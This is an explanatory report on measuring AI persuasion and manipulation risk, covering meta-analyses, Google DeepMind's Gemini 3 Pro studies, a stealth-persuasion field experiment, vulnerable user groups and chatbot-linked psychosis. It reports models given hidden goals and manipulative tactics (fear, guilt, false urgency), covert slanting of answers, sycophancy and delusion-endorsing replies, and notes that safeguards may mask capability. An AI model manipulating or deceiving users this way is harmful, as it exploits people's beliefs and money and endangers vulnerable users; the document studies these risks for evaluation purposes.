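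These areas are all parts of British politics, and their effects were measured on the same outcome scale with similar participants. The results therefore provide little evidence about differences between broader domains, such as politics and personal finance.

### Predicting the effect on an untested issue

A random-effects model combines these ideas. It treats the estimate for issue k, written y_k, as the sum of three parts:

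y_k = μ + u_k + e_k.

Here μ (mu) is the average true effect, u_k is the difference between the true effect on issue k and that average, and e_k is the sampling error. The standard deviation of u_k is τ (tau). Software usually estimates μ and τ together, giving more weight to estimates with less sampling error. Leaving out u_k gives a simpler model in which the true effect is the same on every issue.

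Once the model includes real variation, it can produce two different intervals. A confidence interval shows the uncertainty about the average. For the 598 issues, the 95% interval runs from about 6.9 to 7.9 pp. A prediction interval shows where the true effect on one new issue of the same kind is likely to be. With this many issues, it is approximately

μ ± 1.96 × √(τ² + SE²),

where SE is the standard error of the average. With τ at 2.9 pp, this gives about 1.7 to 13.1 pp.

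More testing can make the confidence interval as narrow as a developer likes, but it can't make the prediction interval narrower than the real variation between issues. If the threshold were 10 pp, the confidence interval would put the average safely below it, yet under the same bell-curve assumption, nearly one issue in five would have a true effect above it. The confidence interval is the right one for harm that depends on the average over many conversations, and the prediction interval is more relevant to a referendum on an untested question.

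Many papers report a statistic called I² (I-squared) instead of τ. It is the share of the variance in the estimates that comes from real differences:

I² = τ²/(τ² + typical sampling variance).

For the 598 issues, I² is 8.4/38.1, or 22%. I² measures the share of the observed variance that comes from true differences between issues, not the size of those differences, though people often read a low I² as a sign that effects hardly vary and a high one as a sign that they vary a lot. If each group had ten times as many people, the sampling variance would fall to about 3 and I² would rise to 74%, even though the true effects would be as spread out as before. A developer can compare τ or a prediction interval with a threshold in percentage points, but not I².

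### AI against human persuaders

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, published in December 2025, applies a random-effects model to whole studies. It covers seven studies that directly compared AI with human persuaders, with 17,422 participants and 12 separate estimates. The studies ranged from conversations about quiz questions to short messages in favour of vaccination, and they used different outcome measures. The meta-analysis puts their results on one scale using Hedges' g, which is the difference between the two groups' means divided by the standard deviation of the outcome, with a small correction for sample size.

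The average difference was 0.02 in AI's favour, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.09. If attitudes have a standard deviation of 25 points, as in the earlier examples, 0.02 is only half a percentage point. I² was 76%, so most of the variation between the estimates was probably real.

If we estimate the sampling variances from the numbers of participants, that variation (τ) is roughly 0.10, and the 95% prediction interval runs from about −0.2 to 0.25. In another setting like these, AI might do anywhere from 5 pp worse than human persuaders to 6 pp better. The later finding that AI beat elite debaters by 4.6 pp is therefore compatible with an average difference close to zero. A developer who read only the average might wrongly assume that AI is no more persuasive than people in any setting that matters.

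The researchers then tested separately whether each of three factors explained the variation: the AI model, whether people had a conversation or read a single message, and the domain, such as politics or health. None had a statistically significant effect by itself. When the researchers combined all three in one statistical model, the factors appeared to explain 82% of the variance between studies, and I² fell from 76% to 36%. I² fell by a smaller proportion because it measures between-study variance as a share of total variance, and the total also fell.

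This is weaker evidence than it appears that model family, format and domain determine how AI compares with people. The researchers warn that the combined model may be overfitted, meaning that it may match chance features of these particular studies. This is very likely, because each of the seven studies has a different combination of model family, format and domain, and the combined model has six adjustable numbers. It can therefore match the studies' averages almost perfectly, whatever caused them to differ. A difference in participants or in the skill of the human persuaders would look like an effect of model family, format or domain.

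Some of the combined model's results are hard to believe. GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 appear more persuasive than GPT-4, relative to humans, by 0.22, whereas the separate analysis of AI models found a slight difference in the opposite direction. Only the GPT-4 studies include both single messages and conversations, because all the studies of the older models used single messages and all the studies of Claude models used conversations. In the GPT-4 studies, the conversations were about politics and the single messages were about health. The combined model can therefore separate format from domain only under the assumption that the difference between health and politics is the same for GPT-4 as for older models.

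The combined model also predicts that GPT-4 would beat human persuaders by 0.44, or about 11 pp, in conversations about health. None of the seven studies tested that combination.

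## Testing manipulation in more than one domain, country and setting

Google DeepMind first tested Gemini 3 Pro for manipulation in a narrow study that involved only people in the United Kingdom, and used the results to help decide that the model was below the company's manipulation threshold. It later tested the same model in a much broader study covering three domains and three countries. A developer who had tested only one of those domains could have found almost no effect or a very large one.

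### The test behind the decision

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes a study of 610 people from the online platform Prolific. In the adversarial condition, 421 people chatted with a model instructed to win them over to a set position and given a list of manipulative tactics it could use. The other 189 people read flashcards with common arguments for or against the position. Researchers recorded everyone's opinion before and after, and whether they would sign a petition or donate to a related cause.

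Gemini 3 Pro and its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, both beat the flashcards on most measures, and the difference between the two models was not statistically significant. Google DeepMind reported that the results "did not near alert thresholds" and concluded that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the critical level. The company does not publish its alert thresholds, so outsiders cannot tell how far below them the results fell.

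The lack of a significant difference between the models is weak evidence that they are equally manipulative. Suppose about 40% of people who talk to a model sign the petition. Even if 421 people talked to each model, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between them would extend almost 7 percentage points either side of the estimate. An improvement of several points could easily go undetected.

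Outside testers also sent the model about 75,000 prompts on subjects such as radicalisation and harm to democracy and found a low rate of overtly harmful responses. This measured how often the model would write such responses, but not whether it could change anyone's mind.

Petitions and donations are sensible measures for political questions, but they provide little evidence of whether a model could talk someone into a risky investment. Google DeepMind says it concentrated on the high-risk domains where its experts considered severe harm "least remote", but it does not name those domains in the report.

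### Nine studies of the same model

In March 2026, Akbulut and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, reported nine studies of Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 participants. The studies covered public policy, finance and health in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. The researchers divided participants about equally between three conditions:

- **Explicit steering:** the model had a hidden goal and instructions to use particular manipulative tactics.
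- **Non-explicit steering:** the model had a hidden goal but no instructions to use those tactics, and the researchers told it not to deceive people or invent misinformation.
- **Information cards:** participants did not talk to a model and turned over cards that favoured one side.

Participants rated their view from 0 to 100, either talked to the model for at least five turns or read the cards, and then rated their view again. They could then commit to an action in principle and commit money.

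| Domain | View on the 0 to 100 scale | Commitment in principle | Commitment of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Support for one of three national policies | Sign a petition | Donate part of a bonus to a campaigning non-profit |
| Finance | Division of a hypothetical sum between a stable and a risky fund | Discuss the strategy with a professional adviser | Stake an extra bonus on the strategy |
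| Health | Preference between two food supplements | Consult a health adviser | Give up part of a bonus for a trial of the supplement |

The researchers invented the non-profits, funds and supplements, because it would be unethical to cause participants real harm.

Some of these actions are odd measures of harmful manipulation. If a chatbot talks someone into a bad investment, seeing a professional adviser probably makes them safer, yet the study counts a request for that advice as a success for the model. The money measure in finance has a similar problem, since people can stake their bonus on a cautious strategy as well as a risky one. A developer who used these measures to set a threshold would need to know whether people had moved toward safer or riskier choices.

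The researchers measured belief change in two ways, depending on where people started. Among those who began on the opposite side from the model, they counted how many crossed the midpoint, which they called a flipped belief. Among everyone else, they counted how many strengthened their belief by moving at least half the remaining distance to the end of the scale. A person who started at 60 had to reach 80, and a person who started at 90 had to reach 95. The results are therefore shares of people who met one of these criteria, and are not directly comparable with an average shift of, say, 9 points on an attitude scale.

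### From counts to odds ratios

Akbulut and colleagues report their main results as odds ratios. The odds of an outcome are the number of people who had it divided by the number who did not. With explicit steering in finance, 316 people strengthened their belief and 328 did not, so the odds were 316/328, or 0.96. With the cards, 99 did and 489 did not, so the odds were 0.20. The odds ratio is

(316/328) / (99/489) = 4.76.

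A ratio of 1 would mean the model did no better than the cards. The table gives the same calculation for each domain and for all three together.

| Strengthened belief | Public policy | Finance | Health | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit steering | 371 of 660 (56%) | 316 of 644 (49%) | 333 of 567 (59%) | 1,020 of 1,871 (55%) |
| Information cards | 312 of 666 (47%) | 99 of 588 (17%) | 315 of 546 (58%) | 726 of 1,800 (40%) |
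| Difference in percentage points | 9 | 32 | 1 | 14 |
| Odds ratio | 1.46 | 4.76 | 1.04 | 1.77 |

The ratios for the separate domains match those in the paper, which gives 95% confidence intervals of 1.17 to 1.81 for policy, 3.65 to 6.21 for finance and 0.82 to 1.32 for health. The pooled ratio of 1.77 does not describe any of these domains, because it is higher than the ratio for policy, much lower than the ratio for finance, and suggests an effect on health that the researchers did not find.

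Chance cannot plausibly explain the result in finance. On a logarithmic scale, the usual scale for comparing odds ratios, the gap between finance and policy is more than six times its standard error. The gap between policy and health is less certain, at only about twice its standard error.

When an outcome is common, an odds ratio is easy to misread as a ratio of probabilities. The share of people who strengthened their belief roughly tripled, from 17% to 49%, but the odds ratio was 4.76.

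### Why finance stands out

Among only the people who talked to the model, the ranking changes to health (59%), policy (56%) and finance (49%). Finance has the highest odds ratio because its cards moved so few people.

If the finance cards had worked as well as the policy cards, the same results from the model would have given an odds ratio of 1.09 for finance instead of 4.76. If the health cards had worked as badly as the finance cards, the ratio for health would have been 7.0, the highest of all.

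The finance cards may have had a weak effect because they were poorly written. They showed short "bulls say" and "bears say" arguments in the style of stock analysts, while the health cards showed reviews supposedly from a focus group, such as "I was out cold in 15 minutes!" Akbulut and colleagues suggest that people may have found the reviews more appealing. If so, the ratio for finance partly reflects the quality of the writing on the cards. Alternatively, people may be reluctant to put even more of their money into one fund, whatever they read. In that case, the model did something difficult by persuading half of them, and the high ratio is a valid reason for concern.

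The study cannot distinguish these explanations because every participant received some persuasive material. A group that gave its views twice without reading anything in between would show how much people's views change on their own in each domain. A developer could then tell whether the comparison condition was weak or the audience was hard to persuade.

Flipped beliefs provide better evidence that finance is different. The finance cards changed the minds of 35% of people and the policy cards changed the minds of 31%, a difference that could be due to chance, yet the model did much better in finance. The next table shows the share of people with each outcome under explicit steering and with the cards, followed by the odds ratio.

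| Outcome | Public policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flipped belief | 49% and 31% (2.10) | 65% and 35% (3.44) | 55% and 46% (1.42) |
| Commitment in principle | 40% and 34% (1.34) | 20% and 17% (1.20) | 21% and 20% (1.07) |
| Commitment of money | 15% and 12% (1.25) | 62% and 52% (1.52) | 11% and 10% (1.16) |

Policy has the highest ratio for commitments in principle, and finance for commitments of money. Health has the lowest ratio on every measure, including strengthened belief. The behavioural ratios are much closer to 1 than most belief ratios. In finance, the model greatly increased the share of people who changed their allocation, but raised the share who staked their bonus by only 10 percentage points.

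Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a conversation helps people with the technical details of investing more than cards do. This would explain why the model did well in finance, but it would also make part of the effect harmless, since people may change their allocation because they understand the funds better. The measure doesn't distinguish those changes from ones caused by manipulation.

The researchers suspect that the model's built-in safeguards explain the health results, because they may have made the model stick closely to the information in its instructions and so made conversations dull. Participants' ratings fit this explanation. On a scale from 1 to 5, people in the explicit steering condition rated the model's knowledge at 3.3 in health, compared with 4.2 in finance and 4.4 in policy. They also found it less helpful and more repetitive in health. With non-explicit steering, the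 model strengthened beliefs about supplements in 50% of people, compared with 58% for the cards.

If safeguards explain the weaker result in health, that result does not measure what the model is capable of. Testing a model with its safeguards on can make a dangerous ability look small, and someone who bypassed them might get results in health closer to those in finance. Running the same tasks on a version of the model without safeguards would settle whether they are the reason.

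King (2026) wrote in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, a blog post about the research, that success in one domain "does not predict success in another". The results show that a developer cannot take an odds ratio from policy and apply it to finance. But the studies tested only one model, so they cannot show whether a model that is unusually manipulative in policy would also be unusually manipulative in finance. If model rankings were stable across domains, as they were across two issues in the experiments by Chen and colleagues, a developer could test one domain often and the others only when the model improved in the first. Finding out would require testing several models in all three domains.

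### Manipulative tactics and changed minds

A test with thousands of people is slow and expensive. Using software to count the manipulative tactics in a model's messages would be much cheaper, and it could replace such a test if the count predicted how many people changed their minds. Akbulut and colleagues tried this in the policy domain, using a language model to look for eight tactics, including appeals to fear, appeals to guilt, false promises and false urgency.

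At least one of the tactics appeared in 30.3% of the model's messages with explicit steering and 8.8% with non-explicit steering. Yet the share of people who strengthened their belief was almost the same, at 56% and 55%. None of the four policy outcomes differed significantly between the two conditions.

Conversations in which the model appealed to fear or guilt were less likely to change beliefs, while those in which it disparaged other groups or cast doubt on sources such as the news were more likely to. No individual tactic was significantly associated with behaviour. The model may have appealed to fear when someone was already resisting, so these correlations do not show that frightening people backfires.

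The counts are also uncertain. When the researchers compared the language model's labels with those of two human raters, the model was about 95% accurate on clear examples but only 57% accurate on a set of difficult ones. Such errors make it harder to detect a real relationship between tactics and success.

Explicit steering had a larger effect than non-explicit steering on three of the eight outcomes in finance and health. It strengthened more beliefs in both domains and flipped more beliefs in health. But the researchers did not count tactics in those domains, and only the non-explicit instructions told the model not to deceive. A developer therefore cannot tell whether the difference came from the tactics, the instruction not to deceive or something else.

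Simulated conversations are an even less reliable guide. When a second language model played the participant, the share of messages with manipulative tactics rose to 64.5% under explicit steering, more than twice the rate with real people. Google DeepMind had used both simulated conversations and logs from its human study to measure how often Gemini 3 Pro used such tactics. It found that the model used them more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, but saw no sign that this made it more effective. The company relied mainly on the human study for its decision about the threshold.

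### What the country comparisons measure

Akbulut and colleagues found differences between countries on all four outcomes in all three domains. Of the 24 pairwise comparisons involving India, 22 were statistically significant. The two exceptions were comparisons with the United Kingdom on flipped beliefs about policy and finance. British and American participants were more alike. The paper's table shows no significant difference between them in 7 of 12 comparisons, although its text gives the figure as 9 of 14.

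The direction of the differences between countries depended on the outcome measured. In policy and health, participants in India were less likely than those in the other countries to strengthen their beliefs, but more likely to commit to an action in principle and to commit money. A developer might therefore conclude that people in India were at lower or higher risk, depending on whether it measured only beliefs or only behaviour. American participants were more likely than British ones to strengthen their policy beliefs and to donate.

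However, these comparisons do not show that the model had a larger effect in one country than in another. The researchers combined the conditions before comparing the countries, so they compared how often people changed their beliefs or acted, not how much more often they did so with the model than with the cards. Suppose that 60% of people in one country sign a petition after talking to the model and 55% sign after reading the cards, while in another country the figures are 30% and 25%. The signing rates differ by 30 percentage points between the countries, but the model adds 5 points in both.

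To find out whether the model's effect varies by country, a developer would calculate an odds ratio for each country and compare them. Even a study of 10,101 people is rather small for this. In the policy domain, the comparison of strengthened beliefs had about 220 people per condition in each country. With groups of that size, a true odds ratio of 1.46 would produce a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1.0 to 2.1, so the study could reliably detect only large differences between countries.

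The policies also differed. Participants in India discussed farm subsidies, a national minimum wage and the employment status of gig workers, while Americans discussed public broadcasting, work requirements for Medicaid and facial recognition by police. A difference in effects between the countries may therefore be a difference between issues, although adapting the topics was sensible because few Americans have a view on Indian fertiliser subsidies. If the true effects on a 0 to 100 attitude scale vary between issues with a standard deviation of 3 points, the average effects in two countries with three issues each would typically differ by about 2.4 points even if their people were equally persuadable.

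A developer could reduce this problem by testing a few issues that make sense everywhere, such as a minimum wage or facial recognition, alongside local ones. The finance task is closer to being the same test everywhere, because participants in every country chose between a stable and a risky fund, though the Indian funds had different names and returns. Crowd-working platforms may also attract different kinds of people in different countries, so differences between the samples may not reflect differences between the populations.

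It is still unsafe to test in one country and assume the result holds elsewhere. The strongest evidence for testing in India is that people there respond and act differently in general, which affects how much harm a given effect would cause. People who readily spend money on a recommendation need protection even if a chatbot is no more persuasive in their country than a leaflet.

### Eight weeks of ordinary use

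Unlike paid participants, people who use a chatbot at home can change the subject or close the window. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) tested how much this freedom matters in a preregistered field experiment on 3,160 people.

One group spent eight weeks with a chatbot that secretly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. Another group used an unmodified chatbot. A third group used the unmodified chatbot and then had one conversation in which the AI openly tried to persuade them.

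| | Change in standard deviations | Change on a yes-or-no policy question |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of stealth persuasion | 0.034 | 1 percentage point |
| One openly persuasive conversation | 0.36 | 21 percentage points |

If attitudes have a standard deviation of 25 points on a 0 to 100 scale, as in the earlier examples, these changes are about 0.9 points for stealth persuasion and 9 points for the open conversation. The latter is close to Hackenburg and colleagues' average of 9.4 points.

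That small effect may be zero. If the three groups were equal in size and the analysis did not adjust for starting attitudes, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.05 to 0.12 standard deviations. Even the top of that range is only a third of the open conversation's effect.

Some of the gap could come from timing, since the effects of a single conversation fade. But even if people kept only about 40% of the change, as they did a month after talking to GPT-4o, the effect would fall from 0.36 to 0.14, still four times the effect of eight weeks of stealth persuasion.

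### Two readings of the gap

Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracy, because chatbots cannot force people into openly persuasive conversations. Simon (2026), an Oxford researcher who studies AI's effects on society, makes a similar argument in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*. Simon accepts that AI can persuade people in experiments but thinks getting their attention is much harder.

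Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, goes further and argues that models have not been as persuasive in the real world as in studies. Every political campaign and intelligence agency can use these models, so we should see the results if they worked as well outside studies. This is some evidence against predictions of irresistible AI persuaders, but weaker evidence against smaller effects, because a campaign that moved an election by one or two points would leave few obvious traces, and nobody has a comparison group for a whole electorate.

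The other reading is that the experiment measured how rarely people are exposed to persuasion, not how persuasive the model is. The open conversation was very effective with participants from the same pool, even on a political question. In a different experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI raised nearly three times as much in real donations as professional canvassers. On this view, the model can already persuade people, and the remaining protection is that most people do not discuss economic policy with a chatbot.

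Secrecy probably doesn't explain why the persuasion worked so poorly. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, telling people about the chatbot's intentions halved its effect, so hiding them should have made it more persuasive, if anything. In *Just the Facts* (2026), a study of conspiracy beliefs, telling people that the AI would try to persuade them reduced its effect by 1.8 points, which could be due to chance. Removing the instruction to persuade, while still letting the AI present relevant facts, also made no detectable difference. Preventing the AI from using facts reduced its effect by about 7 points.

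These results suggest that people in the stealth group may have changed their views little because they saw few arguments and little evidence about the policy. An experiment could test this by randomly varying how often the chatbot brought the policy up. If frequent mentions made stealth persuasion much stronger, the danger would depend on how often a developer or attacker could have the chatbot bring it up before users noticed. If they made no difference, Kalla's result would be more reassuring.

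For setting a threshold, the stealth result is the better guide to harm from a chatbot that slants its answers in everyday political use, while the open conversation better represents a campaign that can get people to talk, as long as the developer also allows for those who refuse. If a campaign persuaded 5% of the people it contacted to have such a conversation, and it shifted their support by the same 21 percentage points, support across everyone contacted would shift by 0.05 × 21, or about 1 percentage point. Eight weeks of stealth persuasion had the same effect on those who used the chatbot.

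Campaigns can also pay for attention. Simon cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional methods. The saving is useful to a campaign but much smaller than the low cost of running a chatbot would suggest.

Kalla's experiment covered only one economic policy, and the attention problem may be less severe in other domains. Someone who asks a chatbot which fund to buy or which supplement to take already wants a recommendation, so a slanted answer would reach them as they are deciding. The 1-point result therefore should not reassure developers about finance, where Gemini 3 Pro changed the most minds in the laboratory. A similar field experiment with investment or health advice would be more informative than another survey experiment on politics.

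King says that Google DeepMind plans to study audio, video, images and AI agents, and is exploring how to ethically test conversations about deeply held personal beliefs. Akbulut and colleagues also name mental health, companionship and romance as areas for future tests. Users of companion chatbots may return every day and raise personal subjects themselves, so testing five-turn conversations with an unfamiliar chatbot is a poor substitute for studying these users.

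## Finding groups of people who are affected more than average

A survey of the general public will include few people who talk to a companion chatbot every day or who are in a mental health crisis. Suppose a model has an effect of 40 percentage points (pp) on 1% of its users and no effect on anyone else. Its average effect is 0.01 × 40, or 0.4 pp, which would be below every threshold considered so far. But if a billion people use the model, that 1% is ten million people.

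An extra 0.4 percentage points is also too small to detect. Even in the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, it would have been smaller than the standard error for the March 2025 version of GPT-4o.

### Why one person's change is not an effect

A person's change combines the model's effect with whatever would have happened anyway. For example, many people give slightly different answers when they rate the same statement twice. A developer therefore can't reliably find the most affected participants by looking for those who moved furthest, or measure the backlash rate by counting those who moved against the message.

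Suppose a model raises everybody's rating by exactly 7 pp, and ratings also fluctuate at random with a standard deviation of 10 pp, roughly the figure estimated earlier for the comparison group in those experiments. About 24% of participants will then finish lower than they started, compared with half without the model. A "backlash rate" of 24% can therefore occur even when the model lowers nobody's rating.

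Lin and colleagues report a real example in the supplement to their election experiments. In Canada, supporters of Mark Carney who had put their chance of voting at 100% lowered it by 1.2 points after a model argued for Carney. People at 100% can only stay there or go down, so this drop does not by itself show backlash. The researchers attribute a similar drop in Poland to regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme answers to be less extreme the second time. Carney supporters who started below 100% went up by 5.4 points, and part of that rise may have the same cause. The difference between Carney supporters who heard the pro-Carney model and those who heard the opposing one was only 0.5 points and could be due to chance.

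Even a perfect experiment leaves individual effects uncertain, as with the hypothetical drug that might save some patients and kill others. In the studies of Gemini 3 Pro, 56% of people strengthened their belief about a policy after talking to the model, compared with 47% after reading cards. It may be that only 9% of people would strengthen their belief after talking to the model but not after reading the cards. It may also be that 53% would, while another 44% would strengthen their belief only after reading the cards. The second case is implausible, but it cannot be ruled out from the two percentages alone.

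A comparison group can sometimes show that people respond differently without showing who they are. If σ_T is the standard deviation of attitude change among people who talked to the model, and σ_C is the figure for the comparison group, the standard deviation of the individual effects must be at least

|σ_T − σ_C|.

The earlier estimates for the third experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues were about 15 and 10 pp, so individual effects had a standard deviation of at least 5 pp. If effects were unrelated to how people would otherwise have answered, the standard deviation was √(15² − 10²), or about 11 pp. Differences between issues account for only about 3 pp of spread, so most of the variation came from something else. Some people may be easier to persuade, or some conversations may have gone better.

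### Groups defined before the test

An experiment can reliably estimate the average effect in a subgroup if researchers define the subgroup by something they record before the conversation, such as country or, in a biology test, laboratory training. Researchers choose at random which participants talk to the model, so the comparison is as fair within the subgroup as in the whole sample.

The difficulty is finding enough members of the group. Suppose a developer wants an 80% chance of detecting that a model's effect on attitudes is 5 pp larger in one group than in everyone else, and attitudes have a standard deviation of 16.5 pp after adjustment for starting views. If the group makes up a share p of a random sample, the developer needs a sample of about 340/(p(1 − p)) people.

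| Group's share of the population | Participants needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1,400 |
| 10% | 3,800 |
| 1% | 34,000 |
| 0.07% | 490,000 |

Larger differences are much easier to detect. With ten group members in each condition, the standard error is about 7 percentage points, so an effect of 40 points would stand out. A developer could find those 20 people in a random sample of about 2,000, but only by asking about the trait that defines the group.

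A small group that is affected much more than average is hard to detect unless researchers ask participants about the trait that defines it. Suppose 1,000 people talk to a model with an average effect of 9 pp, and their changes follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15 pp. About 20 ordinary participants will move by 40 pp or more. If 1% of participants belong to a group with a true effect of 40 pp, the group will add about five, which is little more than the chance variation in that count between experiments.

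Medical imaging has an older example of this problem, which Oakden-Rayner and colleagues (2020) called hidden stratification. They examined a system for detecting collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. It scored 0.87 overall, on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. It scored 0.94 on X-rays that showed a chest drain and 0.77 on those without one. A chest drain is a treatment for a collapsed lung, so the system did worst on untreated patients, who most needed the diagnosis. The original labels recorded collapsed lungs but not drains, so nobody could see the failure until someone labeled the drains. Similarly, a persuasion survey that does not ask about loneliness or delusional beliefs cannot show whether lonely or delusional people are affected more than average.

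### Searching the data for groups

Researchers can also use software to find groups that are affected more than average. One method, the causal forest, repeatedly splits participants by traits such as age or income, choosing the splits that make the estimated effect differ as much as possible between groups. It then combines many such sets of splits to predict the effect for a person with given traits.

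After their Canadian and Polish experiments, Lin and colleagues looked for groups that were affected more than average, using 19 traits in Canada and 18 in Poland. Trust in AI mattered most in Canada, where effects were larger among people who trusted it more. Age mattered most in Poland, where effects were smaller among older people. The software used some participants to choose how to divide people into groups and others to estimate the effects, which guards against mistaking chance patterns for real ones.

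These results are still better treated as hypotheses than as findings, because the relevant part of the Canadian experiment had only 766 participants, the researchers did the analysis after the fact, and the leading trait differed between the two countries. The graphs also vary one trait while holding the others at their median, so they could miss a group defined by an unusual combination, such as people who are young, isolated and very trusting of AI. The result for older Polish voters is mildly reassuring about election persuasion, but it provides little evidence about how older people would respond to a chatbot that recommends investments.

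Party and prior opinion also matter, in different ways for different outcomes. In the US experiment, a model arguing for Kamala Harris increased the share of people who said they would vote for her by 2.1 percentage points, with about the same increase among Harris and Trump supporters. Lin and colleagues suggest that the models mostly changed opponents' preferences and mostly raised supporters' intention to vote, and that these two effects balanced out. The experiments with real petitions showed a similar split between attitudes and behaviour.

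### What small gains from personalisation show

If people differ greatly in which arguments persuade them, a model given information about its listener should be much more persuasive than one without it. Hackenburg and colleagues tested three methods of personalisation. They gave models each participant's starting attitude and written reasons for it, trained models on conversations labelled with nine personal and political details, and used a second model to pick the reply most likely to persuade that participant. On average, personalisation increased persuasion by 0.43 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no method added more than 1 percentage point in any experiment.

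*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result from two experiments on Americans, one with 1,862 people on immigration and one with 1,819 on teachers expressing political views in class. GPT-4 wrote a generic message, wrote one tailored to the reader, or held one of two kinds of conversation. All four approaches shifted attitudes by roughly 2.5 to 4 percentage points, and tailoring had no clear advantage. The experiments were large enough to detect a difference of about 2 points. The paper notes that some other studies have found substantial benefits from AI-tailored messages.

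The Polish experiment is less conclusive. Removing personalisation reduced the roughly 10-point gap in candidate preference by 1.6 points, but the confidence interval ran from a reduction of 6.0 to an increase of 2.9. Removing personalisation also eliminated the model's effect on turnout intentions among supporters of the candidate Rafał Trzaskowski, but not among his rival's supporters.

These results are evidence against large differences between ordinary survey participants in which arguments persuade them. They are weaker evidence against differences in how easily people are persuaded, because tailoring an argument makes no difference to someone whom almost any argument would convince. The 0.43 pp gain is also an average, so it could come from a gain of 43 pp for one person in a hundred and none for the rest. Such a concentrated effect is far-fetched for tax policy, but less so for a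 chatbot that learns over several weeks that a user believes it is conscious.

### People whom surveys rarely reach

Chatbot companies can see users who would probably never join a paid survey. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated how many users showed signs of a crisis in a given week. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used a privacy-preserving tool to analyse 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude.

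| Sign | Share | What the share counts |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | ChatGPT users active in a week |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | ChatGPT users active in a week |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | ChatGPT users active in a week |
| Severe vulnerability | About 0.3% | Claude conversations |
| Severe potential to distort the user's view of reality | Under 0.1% | Claude conversations |

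Sharma and colleagues report that ChatGPT has more than 800 million weekly users. Of 800 million people, 0.07% is 560,000 and 0.15% is 1.2 million, with some overlap between the groups. OpenAI published its estimates in October 2025 and warned that they could change materially as its methods and users changed.

False alarms are a particular problem when conditions are this rare. If the true rate of possible psychosis or mania were 0.05%, and a detection system caught 80% of those users but wrongly flagged 0.03% of everyone else, the measured rate would also be 0.07%. More than 40% of the flags would be false alarms. Even the clinicians who rated ChatGPT's responses for OpenAI agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time.

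A more basic limitation is that these figures count people in trouble, whether or not a chatbot harmed them. Someone with psychosis may talk to ChatGPT about it as they would to a friend. Sharma and colleagues come a little closer to measuring harm. They found that conversations with more vulnerable users were generally more likely to have the potential for harm and to show signs that harm had occurred. But they had no comparison group, and a single transcript rarely shows what the user did next.

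Clinical records can also identify groups by diagnosis. Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026) reports an October 2026 study of 215,712 people who received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center between December 2022 and April 2026. The researchers classified 28 of them, or 0.013%, as having psychosis linked to chatbot use. Of these, 61% were in their first psychotic episode, compared with 29% of another 28 patients who had delusions about AI but no record of using it. The chatbot seemed to have worsened existing symptoms in 64% of the linked cases, and rarely seemed to have started them.

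The figure of 0.013% probably understates the problem, because the researchers could find only patients whose notes mentioned AI. An earlier version of the study, *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting*, reports another 17 patients with psychosis who had neutral interactions with AI. That makes 28 harmful cases among 45 patients with recorded use, or 62%. This rate is surely too high, because doctors are more likely to write about a chatbot when it causes concern. The true rate among patients with psychosis who use chatbots could be almost anywhere between 0.013% and 62%.

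Of the 28 cases, 24 came after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. That model was known for sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. But the months after the release made up more than half of the study period, and chatbot use was growing throughout, so the timing is only weak evidence that GPT-4o in particular contributed.

*Potentially harmful consequences of artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot use among patients*, a Danish study, found a similar pattern after searching psychiatric notes from the Central Denmark Region for mentions of chatbots. PsyPost reports that it found 126 patients, 38 of whom had experienced potentially harmful consequences, including 11 whose delusions had worsened. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, one of the researchers, told Aarhus University that enough is now known to call chatbots risky for people with severe mental illness. However, *The Parallel Consultation*,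 a review of how patients use language models, concludes that the existing evidence cannot establish that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis. Both positions are reasonable, because 38 cases can justify a doctor's advice to be cautious without being enough for a developer to calculate an effect.

There is better evidence on minors' use of AI than on its effects on them. Michigan Medicine's *AI and psychosis* cites data from the research organisation RAND showing that as many as 13% of Americans aged 12 to 21 use generative AI for mental health advice. The figure is 22% among those aged 18 to 21, which are peak years for the onset of psychosis. Hackenburg and colleagues recruited only adults, so even their very large sample cannot show how a 14-year-old would respond.

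### Replaying conversations that went wrong

Researchers can test new models on vulnerable users' past conversations without exposing anyone to further risk. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) analysed about 391,000 messages from 19 people whose chatbot use had led to serious harm. About half of the logs contained invented scientific theories, such as ones about faster-than-light travel, and about half contained discussions of whether the AI was conscious.

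*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) built a test from such logs, using 589 stretches of conversation from 18 users. It gave newer models the history up to each user message and had another model judge their replies. In the original conversations, 86% of the chatbots' replies showed delusion-related behaviour, such as endorsing a false belief. The rate was 16% for GPT-5.4, 64% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70% for a version of Grok 4.20.

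Comparing models with the 86% rate overstates how much they have improved, because the researchers deliberately picked stretches in which the chatbot behaved badly. When they ran GPT-4o again on the same histories, its rate was 50%, although it had written most of the original replies. Compared with that fairer baseline, GPT-5.4 is still much better, but Gemini 2.5 Pro looks worse.

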